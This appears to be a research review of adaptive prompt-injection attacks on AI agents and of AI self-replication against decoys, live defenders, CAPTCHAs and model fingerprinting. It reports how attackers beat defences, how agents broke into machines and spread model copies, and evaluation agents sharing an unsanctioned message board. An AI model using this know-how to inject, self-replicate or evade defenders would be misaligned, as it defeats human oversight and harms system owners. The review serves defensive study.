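Nasr and colleagues used four kinds of attacker, which differ in what changes as the attack goes on.

| Attacker | What changes | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient method | The input text alone | A program uses the target's weights to calculate which substitutions make the wanted output more likely |
| Search | The context of a frozen model | Gemini 2.5 Pro reads earlier attempts with their scores and proposes new ones |
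| Reinforcement learning | The attacker model's weights | A model makes five attempts per session, and training updates it across sessions |
| People | What they know | More than 500 contestants compete for $20,000 in prizes |

The search attacker is the most relevant here because it shows how much a model can achieve without changing its weights. At each step, it read a selection of earlier attempts, along with the target's replies and another model's scores from 1 to 10, and then wrote eight new attempts.

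The reinforcement learning attacker adapted in context as well as through its weights, because within a session it received each reply and score before trying again.

### How far the frozen attacker got

The search attack targeted eight of the defences in AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents handle simulated email, travel bookings and workplace chat while reading text that may contain planted instructions. The table compares a fixed attack with the search and gives the median number of queries before the first success.

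| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro: fixed attack | Search | Median queries | GPT-5 Mini: search | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 75% | 58 |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 14 | 47% | 73.5 |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 14 | 69% | 38 |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 81% | 81 |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 75% | 45 |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 56% | 76 |
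| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 49% | 82 |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 20 | 71% | 110 |

Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching change the prompt to keep the model's attention on the user's request. Four other defences are separate detectors that screen text for attacks. MELON runs the agent a second time without the user's request and looks for actions that it still takes. MetaSecAlign is a model trained to ignore planted instructions. Its developers had reported that attacks succeeded 2% of the time, but the search succeeded 96% of the time.

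The fixed attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence, but the search succeeded on 75% of tasks. The choice of model also mattered more than most of the defences did. Undefended GPT-5 Mini resisted the search about as well as Gemini 2.5 Pro did with PIGuard, which reduced the share of ordinary tasks Gemini completed from 74% to 39%.

The medians leave out tasks on which the search never succeeded, so they understate the difficulty of the harder combinations. Most searches stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries, well short of the 800-query limit. On 29 scenarios that both the search and the contestants attempted, the search succeeded in 69%. In every scenario, at least one contestant succeeded, but that result combines the attempts of hundreds of people. Of the three people who attempted all 29, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search.

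Adaptive attacks also succeeded more often than fixed ones in later tests, though the numbers were smaller. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), which used the small model Qwen3-4B as the target, the strongest fixed attack on each defence succeeded 21.7% of the time on average, and the strongest adaptive attack succeeded 41.8% of the time.

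Changing the input alone seems to be the weakest approach. The gradient method reached a 96% success rate against RPO, a prompt-based defence against jailbreaks. Prompt injection is harder because the attacker has to make the agent take one exact action. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) found that a gradient method succeeded in 24.1% of attempts against Qwen3-4B, while a search by a frozen GPT-5 succeeded in 45.2%. Replacing the gradient calculation with random substitutions did not make the results worse.

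### Frozen against updated weights

*The Attacker Moves Second* does not cleanly compare attackers with frozen weights to attackers with updated weights, because it used reinforcement learning against four defences and search against the other eight, on different benchmarks. RPO was the only defence it tested with two automated methods, and the second was reinforcement learning (98% attack success), not search.

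*Learning to Inject* (Chen, Zhang and Tramèr, 2026) tested an attacker model in two conditions, with its weights updated during the attack and with them frozen. The attacker was a Qwen model with only 1.5 billion parameters, and it had 260 queries for each of 144 pairings of a banking task with a planted instruction. A second model could compare each attempt with the best one so far, which gave the attacker some guidance even when every attempt failed.

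| Attacker | Success against GPT-4.1-nano | Success against GPT-5-nano |
|---|---|---|
| Updated weights, with judge | 97.7% | 36.6% |
| Frozen weights, with judge | 88.3% | 19.4% |
| Updated weights, no judge | 95.1% | 25.0% |
| Frozen weights, no judge | 90.5% | 17.4% |

Freezing the attacker's weights only slightly reduced its success against the easy target but cut it by nearly half against the hard one. The frozen attacker also gained little from the judge, which added about three successes in 144 tasks against GPT-5-nano and slightly lowered success against GPT-4.1-nano. This fits Kwon and colleagues' finding that small models hardly learn from rewards in context.

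Chen and colleagues also rebuilt the search attack from *The Attacker Moves Second*, giving it the same small model, judge and number of queries. It succeeded in 13.9% of tasks against GPT-5-nano. The original attack used Gemini 2.5 Pro, a far more capable model, so the low success rate mostly reflects how badly a very small model runs a search.

*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar comparison at OpenAI with much larger models. OpenAI started from the weights of GPT-5.5 and trained an attacker, GPT-Red, on attacking other models, with about as much computation as it uses for reinforcement learning on its products. GPT-Red and an ordinary GPT-5.5 ran in the same harness on ten data-theft tasks against a coding agent that used GPT-5.4 mini. The two did about equally well on the easier tasks, but on the harder ones GPT-5.5 stalled while GPT-Red kept finding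 successful attacks.

In both studies, weight updates mattered most against hard targets. The Qwen attacker trained on the target it was attacking, whereas GPT-Red trained beforehand on other scenarios, as did the models that Singh and colleagues trained for hidden changes. During the test, GPT-Red adapted only in context.

Wallace and colleagues also tested whether attackers with frozen weights learn from their attempts or succeed only because they make many. A frozen model that saw the results of its earlier queries succeeded more often than one that made the same number of independent attempts, and the gap grew with the number of queries. Some of its success therefore came from in-context adaptation.

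### Stronger frozen attackers

*Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents* (2025) showed that a reasoning model given only a system prompt could plan and carry out a jailbreak over several conversational turns. Google DeepMind's *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, November 2026) tested much stronger models working in groups. It used eight teams of two agents, which shared notes and could see one another's best attempts. Each agent had 20 queries, 320 in total. The table shows the percentage of 100 scenarios in which the target resisted every attempt.

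| Target | Gemini 3.6 Flash attacking, 150 queries | Gemini 3.8 Flash attacking, 150 queries | Gemini 4 Argon attacking, 150 queries | Gemini 4 Argon attacking, 320 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 17% | 11% | 3% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 76% | 73% | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100% | 100% | 87% | 66% |
| Kimi K3 | 9% | 7% | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 8% | 7% | 1% | 1% |

No attacker's weights changed during the test, but the strongest model adapted best, as on ARC-AGI-3. The two Flash models could not break Gemini 4 Argon within 150 queries. An attacker as strong as Argon broke it in 13 scenarios within 150 queries and in 34 within 320, so successes were still rising after 150 queries, whereas the 2025 search levelled off.

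These rates probably overstate the danger to a deployed product, because Kurakin and colleagues switched off the protections that normally surround Gemini. The attackers' goals were also harmless actions unrelated to the user's request, so the target had no dangerous-looking action to refuse.

Argon succeeded in many more scenarios when the harness saved each successful strategy for use in later ones. With Gemini 3.8 Flash as the target and a limit of 150 queries, it succeeded in 65 scenarios without saved strategies and 95 with them. Argon apparently needed strategies learned from the current target, because a ready-made collection from attacks on an older Gemini brought it only one more success. The same collection considerably helped the weaker Flash attacker.

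### Defences that held better

Some models now resist adaptive attacks much better than those of 2025. In tests by Hofer and colleagues, a frozen attacker succeeded in under 5% of attempts against GPT-5. Repeated attempts can still make a success much more likely, however. One of the two search methods succeeded at least once in four separate runs on 30% of the tasks.

The most successful defences do not rely on the target model's judgment. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine set-ups against an attacking model that revised its attacks over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that depended on the target model to protect itself eventually failed. A filter in ordinary code, which checked each reply before the user saw it, let nothing through in 15,000 attacks. Attackers cannot persuade code like this, but it works best when the defender knows exactly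 what to look for, such as a particular secret.

*Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result for permissions. A frozen Gemma attacker, given up to ten attempts per scenario, never authorized a forbidden action, because that decision was made outside the model. The attacker tried this only 12 times, but the paper also proves that the attacker's text cannot affect the decision.

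Other designs, such as CaMeL, have the agent set its plan before it reads any untrusted text, so it cannot do tasks in which the next step depends on what it reads. Nasr and colleagues left these designs out because the attacks were bound to fail in most of their scenarios. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that, as of June 2026, nobody knew whether checks on an agent's actions would withstand a strong attacker that knew the rules.

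### When the defender also changes

In most of these experiments, only the attacker learns. *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026) describes the result as a growing imbalance. It found that a guard stopped nearly every fixed attack but failed in about a third of episodes once the attacker adapted.

OpenAI trained an attacker, GPT-Red, and a varied group of defenders against each other, updating the weights of both sides after every round. GPT-Red's success rate against a given defender rose when it found a new approach, fell as the defender learned to resist it, and rose again with the next approach. In a smaller experiment, defenders trained against a learning attacker became more robust than those trained against an attacker whose weights stayed fixed.

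OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. Against the finished model, GPT-Red succeeded in fewer than 4% of attempts at planting instructions in what an agent reads. OpenAI's summary of *GPT-Red* (2026) gives a rate of 0.05% for injections placed directly in the conversation. One class of attack that had worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 now works less than 10% of the time. But the defender was trained last, since GPT-Red had trained only against models up to GPT-5.5. GPT-Red could adapt to GPT-5.6 only in context, by querying it, without updating its weights.

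Defenders can also update their defences without training. In *CAITLYN* (2026), an attacker allowed five yes-or-no queries per attack produced 38 variants that got past a set of detection rules. A single update to the rules caught all 38, but false alarms rose from 0.4% to 2.0% of harmless inputs. The attacker can still write new variants, which are harder to catch than known ones.

In *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026), two agents took turns, one attacking flaws in programs and the other repairing them. The attacker won 115 of the 117 rounds in which the defender had changed the code. In one case, the repair stopped the original attack, but the attacker read the repair and found a way past it.

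*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) gives two conditions for a defender to make steady progress. Each reported weakness must be repaired by the next round, and later updates must not undo earlier repairs. If both hold and the number of possible attacks is finite and stops growing, the defender can eventually run out of reported weaknesses to repair. Natural language allows so many variants that repairing them one at a time would take far too long, so each repair has to cover many attacks. Training on large numbers of varied attacks may do this better than patching a single flaw.

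### Limiting what an attacker can learn

The attackers in *The Attacker Moves Second* could query a fixed defence hundreds of times and read its replies. The operator of a real system can limit the number of attempts, reveal less about each one, and change the defence.

Limiting attempts gives an attacker fewer chances to succeed by luck and fewer chances to learn. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 9.6% in ten attempts (1 − 0.99¹⁰) and 96% in 320. An attacker that learns gains even more from extra attempts, because each one can improve the next. Against undefended Gemini 2.5 Pro, a limit of ten queries would have stopped more than half of the successful searches, which needed a median of 13. The limit has to cover all the attackers together. In Google DeepMind's test, 16 agents made at most 20 queries each but pooled what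 they learned from all 320.

Withholding scores makes each attempt less informative, because an attacker who sees a score from 1 to 10 can tell which of two failures came closer. A yes-or-no answer can at best halve the number of possibilities, which is one bit of information, so five answers can single out one possibility in 32. This requires success and failure to be equally likely each time. If the attacker expects only 1% of attempts to succeed, an answer carries about 0.08 bits on average, so it takes about 12 answers to learn as much as from one evenly balanced answer.

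In experiments, attackers did worse with less information, though often not by much. When Kurakin and colleagues hid the target's reasoning from a Gemini 3.8 Flash attacker, resistance within 150 queries rose from 61% to 73% for one target and from 92% to 100% for another. The search attack on MELON, with Llama 3.3 70B as the underlying model, succeeded in 76% of tasks when the attacker had no information about the defence and in 95% when it had the defence's design.

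A defender usually cannot hide whether an attack succeeded. An attacker that wants an email, for example, will see it arrive. Attackers can also replace missing scores with their own estimates, as Chen and colleagues did with a judge. Those estimates raised success against GPT-5-nano by 11.6 points for the attacker with updated weights and by 2.1 points for the one with frozen weights. Withholding scores may therefore hinder a weak frozen attacker more than one that is still training.

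When the defence changes, an attacker's old results become unreliable, like the old probes in *AdaExploreBench*. The attacker therefore learns less from 25 attempts before a change and 25 after it than from 50 against a fixed defence. General approaches may still carry over, which is probably why strategies from an older Gemini helped the weaker attacker against a newer Gemini.

All three measures are much less effective if the attacker can practise elsewhere first. OpenAI had GPT-Red attack an AI agent that ran a vending machine in the company's office. GPT-Red tried its attacks on a close simulation, then achieved all three of its goals against the live agent, including cancelling another customer's order. Practice on a different model is less dependable. Hofer and colleagues found that gradient attacks tuned on Qwen3-4B worked 22% to 36% of the time on larger Qwen models but less than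 2% of the time on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Yet attacks that Chen and colleagues tuned on GPT-5-nano succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Flash in 1.7% of trials on one set of tasks and 55.8% on another, so a defender cannot assume that attacks tuned on a different model will fail.

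## Self-replication tests and defended networks

When someone shuts down an agent and deletes its files, everything it has worked out is lost unless a copy is running somewhere else. An agent self-replicates when it copies itself onto another computer and starts the copy there. Some researchers have tested whether agents can do this, and others have tested how attacking agents cope with decoys and live defenders, but very little of this work combines the two.

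### The steps that stopped earlier models

In April 2025 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) introduced RepliBench, a benchmark that divides self-replication into 20 families of tasks. The families cover four areas: obtaining a model's weights, obtaining money and computing power, starting a copy, and keeping it running. The tasks include passing the identity checks that financial services require and buying computing time from a cloud provider.

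*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 families when one success in ten attempts counted as a pass. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) tracked 11 of the 20 evaluations over time. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models had passed 60%. Models did best at obtaining money and computing power but still had trouble starting a copy and keeping access to the machine it ran on. AISI does not give a separate score for identity checks.

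RepliBench scores a simplified version of each step separately, whereas a real agent would have to complete all the steps in sequence, undetected. If an agent had an independent 60% chance of completing each of four steps, it would complete all four 13% of the time (0.6⁴). As of 25 November 2026, no later post on AISI's blog had a title about self-replication, so the best evidence on newer models comes from elsewhere.

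### From 6% to 81% in nine months

In May 2026, Air and colleagues at Palisade Research tested the steps together. An agent had to break into a second computer and leave a working copy of a model and its harness there. The table gives the results for commercial models.

| Model | Released | Refused | Working copy, when it did not refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 0 of 36 | 6% |
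| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 6 of 43 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 4 of 40 | 81% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 of 50 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 42 of 127 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 46 of 82 | 33% |

If refusals count as failures, GPT-5.4's success rate falls to 15% and Opus 4.6's to 73%. The commercial models had no access to their own weights, so they installed an open model, Qwen3.5-122B, instead of copying themselves. Open models copied their own weights, and the best of them, Qwen3.6-27B, succeeded in 33% of the runs it did not refuse.

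The Claude models improved at installing the copy. All three could already break in, taking full control of the target in at least 97% of runs, but Opus 4 left a working copy in only two of 36. The harness and the target were the same for all three, so the improvement most likely came from new weights. Starting a copy had been one of the weak points in AISI's results, and within nine months a newer model could usually do it.

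The conditions were easy because the researchers built each target with a single simple weakness and no other protection, and told the agent which machine to attack. Nobody responded to the break-in or tried to remove the copy, so the experiment did not test keeping access, the other weak point in AISI's results. Air and colleagues think the main bottleneck outside the laboratory would be finding machines that are both vulnerable and powerful enough to run the model.

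### What the copies inherited

Each copy of an open model received the weights, the harness and the original prompt. Air and colleagues do not report any agent passing on notes or lessons. Each copy therefore started with what its parent had started with, and the experiment did not test heritable change, meaning a change that a parent passes on to its copy.

The copies could still adapt in context. In one demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B spread from one machine to three others in 2 hours 41 minutes, with no human help after the first prompt. Each target had a different weakness, and each new copy had to find it without information about how its parent had succeeded.

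In a separate series with Qwen3.5-122B, the success rate was 19% at the first step, 9% at the second and 6% at the third, not counting refusals. The researchers started the later steps from copies that had already succeeded. If a single line of copies made one attempt at each step, it would complete all three about once in a thousand tries (0.19 × 0.09 × 0.06).

However, a spreading agent could try more than once. The number of copies grows if each copy makes more than one new working copy, on average, before someone removes it. To do that, each copy would need about 17 attempts at a 6% success rate, or two at 81%. A defender can therefore stop the spread without stopping every attempt, by lowering the success rate or removing copies sooner. Each copy took 30 to 60 minutes to make, while organizations typically take ten days to detect an intrusion, according to a 2024 industry figure that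 Air and colleagues cite.

### Decoys

Decoys are fake files, passwords or whole computers that a defender sets up to mislead intruders. An early test in *Perry* (2025) gave promising but limited evidence that they work. Claude 3.7 Sonnet stole data in two of ten trials without decoys and in none of 30 with them, ten for each of three decoy strategies. It spent about 90% of its commands on the decoys. But the model rarely succeeded even without decoys, and if they had no effect, both successes would still fall among the ten trials without them about 6% of the time.

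Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test in *AgentSnare*, with four attacking models and 15 web applications. The table shows how many applications each model compromised in at least one of three attempts.

| Attacker | No defence | Planted decoys | Fixed imitation computer | Imitation with replies from a language model | AgentSnare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13 | 13 | 9 | 7 | 0 |
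| GLM-5.3 | 11 | 11 | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| MiniMax M3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Total of 60 | 29 | 29 | 19 | 13 | 0 |

Decoys planted in advance made no difference to the totals. The agents adapted in context well enough to get past them, ignoring some because they did not fit what the agents were investigating and abandoning others after one or two checks.

AgentSnare's decoys also adapt. A small language model generates new files and records as the agent explores, and ordinary software keeps them consistent with everything the agent has already seen. This consistency seems to matter. In a separate test with another attacker, when GPT-6 Luna wrote the decoys, attacks got through on four of 15 applications without this software and on one with it.

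The agents could still reach the real applications throughout, and they kept directing some of their actions at them. Each attempt was limited to 200 actions, and about half of these went to the decoys, so an attacker with more time might have done better.

Attackers can also learn to expect decoys. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) cites earlier work in which agents skipped machines they suspected were fake. Wang and colleagues tested an attacker designed to look for decoys. It compromised three of 15 applications when they had no defence and none when they were protected by AgentSnare. This result is encouraging for defenders, but the test is weak because there were only three successful attacks to prevent.

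### Exploits that worked on the wrong machine

In *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents*, Roh, Ryu and colleagues (2026) combined decoys with rerouting. Once the defence identified an agent as an attacker from its behaviour, it sent all the agent's later requests to an isolated copy of the application without notifying the agent.

This reduced the number of applications that Claude Opus 4.8 compromised from 26 of 40 to five. For ARTEX, a system that criminals and spies have used in real intrusions, running here on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the number fell from 20 of 40 to none, although only 31 of its defended runs were valid. On 20 applications not used to design the defence, ARTEX's total fell from 15 to none.

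ARTEX's attacks still worked on the isolated copy in 14 of the 40 cases and 12 of the 20. The agent had got past the application's own protection, but by then it was attacking the wrong machine. This is a silent fault, like those in ToolMaze, because the agent gets no error message indicating that anything has changed, even when an attack succeeds.

ARTEX sometimes became suspicious, usually after cross-checking a result, but it did not always act on the suspicion consistently. It reported a planted secret as genuine in 30 of 110 valid runs with decoys, and in five of those 30 it had correctly labelled something else a decoy. Opus 4.8 never submitted a planted secret in 80 runs. A stronger agent may therefore be harder to fool in this way, but the two attackers also worked under different instructions.

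The defence depends on recognizing the same attacker across requests, which the experiment's design guaranteed. Roh and colleagues did not compare rerouting attackers with blocking them, and they kept only one run per application for each defence.

### Closing the weakness

The applications in these decoy experiments stayed vulnerable. *Optional Traps* (Ghifiardi, 2026) compared decoys with repairing the weakness. A model with 4 billion parameters stole protected records in all 20 sessions when the weakness was open and in none of 20 when it was closed. Replacing the weakness with a trap also reduced thefts to zero, and it let the defender identify the agent and cut off its access in 19 sessions.

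Where the defender places a decoy also matters, because an agent that already has a working route does not need to explore. In an earlier pair of sessions, a 9.7-billion-parameter model ignored every decoy and went straight to the real weakness.

In a later trial, three agents used the bait and lost access within a minute. These small models evidently did not recover, since all 58 of their later requests failed, including some that reused the bait minutes later. Traps can also catch legitimate agents. In another trial, one such agent used a planted password instead of the correct one it already had, and lost its access.

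### Live defenders

A live defender can respond to the attacker's actions. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 attack simulated networks with and without defending agents. On two of the networks, success meant capturing planted files within an hour.

| Network | No defender | One machine defended | Every machine defended |
|---|---|---|---|
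| 6 machines | 6 of 6 files | 4 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| 30 machines | 20 of 30 files | 18 to 21 of 30 | 0 of 30 |

Defending one machine barely helped on the larger network, because the attacker used ordinary in-context adaptation to switch to undefended machines with the same weakness.

Defending every machine stopped the attacker completely, but on the larger network the defenders did this by making every server unreachable. This would leave the network of little use to its owners, so the result overstates how well a working organization could defend itself.

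Results were mixed on two more realistic networks. The defender, also Opus 4.6, had a 30-minute head start, full knowledge of the network and administrator access. On a company network, the attacker took 12 hours 9 minutes to gain full control, compared with 4 hours 11 minutes without a defender. It recovered from the defender's changes by exploiting an oversight in how the defender had made them. The attacker compromised six machines, compared with 11 without a defender, though an earlier undefended session had also reached only six, partly because some machines crashed.

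On a defended network modelled on two critical organizations, the attacker compromised nothing in almost seven hours. It spent most of that time searching unsuccessfully for a way around the block. Without a defender, it had needed about 48 hours over several sessions to take control of the whole network, so a longer defended run might have ended differently.

These results come from very few runs, and most of the researchers work for two security companies, one of which supplied the realistic networks. With its weights unchanged, the same attacking model recovered from one defender's changes but not from another's. The difference depended largely on whether the defender had left another route open.

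### Spreading agents and shared experience

There is little direct evidence on how self-replicating agents fare against defenders. Air and colleagues studied self-replication without a defender, while the attackers in the decoy and live-defender experiments did not try to copy themselves. In July 2026, AISI wrote that its simulated networks still lacked active defenders, defensive tools and any penalty for setting off alerts.

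A useful test would have a defender close the route that the first agent used, then compare copies that received its notes with copies that received only the weights, harness and prompt. If both groups failed, the notes were not enough. If only the group with notes succeeded, inheriting the first agent's lesson made the difference. If both succeeded equally often, each copy could adapt on its own. Until someone runs such a test, researchers have to infer the effect of inherited lessons on a spreading agent from safer tasks, such as the robot control tasks in which Astra's notes also helped weaker models.

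Agents can also share lessons without copying themselves. About 1,200 OpenAI evaluation agents shared an unsanctioned message board in July 2026, and Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) judged in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that together the agents had reached milestones that none would probably have reached alone. Agents can learn from another agent's failed attempt and avoid repeating it, and shutting down the agent that failed does not erase what the group has learned. To remove the lesson, a defender has to find every copy of the shared record or change the system again so that the lesson no longer applies.

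## Which defensive changes call for heritable change

A defender can try to make an agent's lessons useless by changing the system again. How long the new change holds depends on whether the agent can get past it with a few more commands or needs something that its copies would also have to receive, such as notes or new weights. Nobody has tested one agent against the whole range of defensive changes, so sorting them this way means combining the experiments on adaptation with tests of particular defences.

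### Four questions about a change

Four questions help to predict what it would take to overcome a change:

1. Can the agent observe the change? An error message makes it obvious. A service that accepts an old request and quietly drops part of it gives no sign unless the agent checks the result.
2. Does the model already have the skill that the new route needs? If a model can't follow motion in a video, knowing that the new login test uses motion won't help it.
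3. Does the agent get enough feedback within its budget? Finding a new route might take 30 attempts when the service allows only ten per session.
4. Does the barrier depend on the weights, or on something that no learning supplies? Training can improve a model's perception, but it can't reveal a password that appears nowhere in the training data.

The answers place a change in one of five classes.

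| Class | Example | What gets the agent past it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Met in context | A moved file or an announced new rule | Reading and trying within one run | Measured |
| 2. Met late or unreliably | A rule that changes without notice | Noticing the change and relearning | Measured |
| 3. Met only with saved state | A route that takes more attempts than one run allows | Notes, skills or code from earlier runs | Measured in simulations, inferred for live systems |
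| 4. Likely to need new weights | A test of a perceptual skill that the model lacks | A retrained or different model, or sometimes a tool | Measured for a few models, otherwise inferred |
| 5. Met by neither | A secret key, a verified identity or access to hardware | The key, identity or hardware itself | Inferred from how the barriers work; durability in practice unknown |

Classes 3 and 4 call for heritable change. An agent can handle classes 1 and 2 without passing anything on. In class 5, changing the agent helps only if the change supplies the missing item.

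Whether a defensive change calls for heritable change depends on the agent as well as the defense, because a puzzle that stops one model may not slow another. It also depends on what it means to say an agent "cannot" adapt, since an agent that could succeed with a prompt it has not yet found does not need new weights.

### Changes that fixed weights can handle

Moving a file or announcing a rule does little to hinder a capable agent. In the terminal tasks, giving agents a note that described the hidden change recovered an average of 72% of the lost performance. Such a change gains a defender little time unless it also closes the other routes to the goal.

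An unannounced change can delay an agent for longer than an announced one. The best of the eight models in *AdaExploreBench* scored only 64% for recognizing what had changed. But the defender can't predict how long this will last, because the agent already has the skills it needs, and an instruction to check its results or one informative error message can end the delay.

Saved state becomes necessary when one run can't supply enough evidence. Suppose finding a new route takes 30 attempts and a service ends each session after ten. An agent that records its failures could finish in the third session, while one that starts from nothing each time would need luck to find the route within ten attempts. Saved rules accounted for most of EvoBelief's gain on the harder MiniGrid tasks, and saved strategies helped Google DeepMind's teams of attackers in a test closer to a real defence.

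### CAPTCHAs built around gaps in perception

A CAPTCHA is a puzzle that a website uses to keep out automated visitors. *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes how successive designs failed. Neural networks learned to read distorted text, and later ones learned to identify objects in photographs. Websites then turned to logic puzzles such as Bingo, where the visitor swaps two cells to complete a row. Leading models now solve 80% to 90% of these logic puzzles.

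Liu and colleagues designed 27 new types of puzzle around things that people do easily and agents do badly. Some show a shape that is visible only while it moves. Others require the visitor to remember how a die has rolled or to drag a jigsaw piece into place. People solved 98.8% of the puzzles, in 31 seconds on average. The best model, GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting, solved 5.9%. To limit costs, they tested it on only 135 of the 519 puzzles, according to their project page.

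These scores are low partly because the researchers kept a type of puzzle only if Gemini 3 Flash solved under 30% of the samples and people solved over 90%. Further tests are more informative about what the agents lacked. More reasoning raised Gemini 3 Flash's score only from 0.6% to 3.2%. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0%, 1.5% and 4.4% in three harnesses. Agents often looked at the right part of the page and then did the wrong thing, such as clicking "Submit" without dragging the piece.

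New weights made a much larger difference. *UI-Venus-2 Technical Report* (2026), from Ant Group, gives scores for two open models before and after further training. On 15 of the 27 types, Qwen3.5-9B rose from 2.8% to 47.6% and Qwen3.6-27B from 14.1% to 54.5%. These scores can't be compared with GPT-5.2's 5.9%, which covers a different selection of types, but both models clearly improved. On a separate set of spatial puzzles, the smaller model rose from 4.9% to 42.8%.

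This is the best evidence that some defences call for new weights, but it is incomplete because no study first gave a model the best available prompts and tools and then trained that same model. The harness can also supply a missing skill. Help Net Security's *An AI CAPTCHA solver talked itself out of the right answer* describes a simple program that solved puzzles on which several large models did poorly. Adding such a tool would be a heritable change outside the weights.

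*MirrorCAPTCHA* (2026) offers weaker support from CAPTCHAs found on 2,095 real websites. An 8-billion-parameter model trained for the task did better than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the two models differ in much more than that training, and Gemini 2.5 Pro is now old.

### A target visible only through motion

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible in Space, Visible in Time*, isolated one missing skill more precisely. Their puzzle is a three-second video of moving dots. Some dots form a short text, a rotating object or a person performing an action, while the background dots drift differently. A single frame shows little or nothing of the figure, but people see it as soon as the dots move. The visitor chooses among six answers.

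People chose correctly 99.6% of the time. Ten models using the same browser harness scored between 13.8% and 16.8%, compared with 16.7% for guessing. When the models received frames from the videos directly instead of operating a browser, the best score was still only 20.9%, so clumsy use of the browser was not the main problem.

Removing only the background dots raised GPT-5.4's score from 16.8% to 61.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 13.8% to 68.0%. Seven of the ten models then read the text at least 96% of the time, so their difficulty had been separating it from the moving background. Recognizing a person's action was harder, and the best model scored 29.5% even without the background.

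An agent that guesses passes one puzzle in six, because there are only six answers. A website could require three correct answers in a row. If the puzzles were independent, a guessing agent would then pass once in 216 tries and a person nearly 99% of the time (0.996³).

A failure is evidence that a model needs new weights only if it persists under good prompting. *Chronological Blindness* (2026) tested how well models reason about time in images. Some models failed because they gave answers in the wrong format or did not connect what they saw with the permitted answers, and better prompts partly fixed this. Even with those prompts, the best open model scored only about 0.40, compared with 0.89 for people. Further training narrowed the remaining gap.

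### How long the perceptual gaps may last

Zhang and colleagues leave open whether machines will eventually solve their puzzles. Chong (2026), in *Perceptual Gaps*, likewise leaves open whether a weakness is temporary. No model in that study, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, solved a single CAPTCHA made of letters drawn with keyboard characters.

Early signs suggest that newer models perceive motion better. In *Lost in Motion* (2026), GPT-5.4 Thinking tracked a rotating gauge in one example where three other models failed. In another example, with a straight gauge that rose and fell, all four failed.

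None of these studies tested GPT-6 Astra or any other model that did well on ARC-AGI-3, so we don't know whether the strongest current models would pass their tests. The best score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 0.5% to nearly 100% in about six months, which is a reason to be cautious about applying these studies' results to those models.

A defence may last longer if it tests several skills at once. *HLL* (2026) tested eight agents on interactive CAPTCHAs and found that they did worse on cluttered pages, and worse still when a correct answer counted only with a valid record of the actions that led to it. Time limits could also help for now, since models with high reasoning settings took 16 to 77 minutes on some of the puzzles by Liu and colleagues.

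### Recognizing a model by its answers

A defender could also try to identify the model behind an agent and restrict it. Identification depends on habits that training leaves in the weights and that are hard to hide with prompts.

Parikh (2026), in *Forty Questions*, identified models from one-word answers to requests such as "Name a smell". He recorded how often each of 94 models gave each answer, usually from eight samples per question, and then found the model most likely to have produced a new set of answers. Suppose model A answered "petrichor" in six of eight samples and model B in one. The method adds 0.1 to each count, so a new "petrichor" is 6.1/1.1, or about 5.5, times as likely to come from A as from B. Two independent answers with that ratio make A about 31 times as likely as B. With 40 answers, the method picked the exact model 92.5% of the time, compared with 1.1% by chance.

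Two short system prompts lowered the method's accuracy by 6 to 16 points for the 14 models tested, but accuracy under those prompts was still 91% to 94% with 31 questions asked four times each. The models' most common answers also stayed mostly the same for weeks or months. However, Parikh reports that one sentence about tone cut another method's detection score for copied models from 0.978 to 0.547. Some fingerprints evidently depend much more on the prompt than others.

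*CAPTA* (2026) uses the same principle, comparing an agent's repeated choices with the known preferences of each model. *Black-Box Forensics for Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) identified the underlying model from ordinary conversation with 98% accuracy and distinguished between two system prompts for the same model with 91% accuracy.

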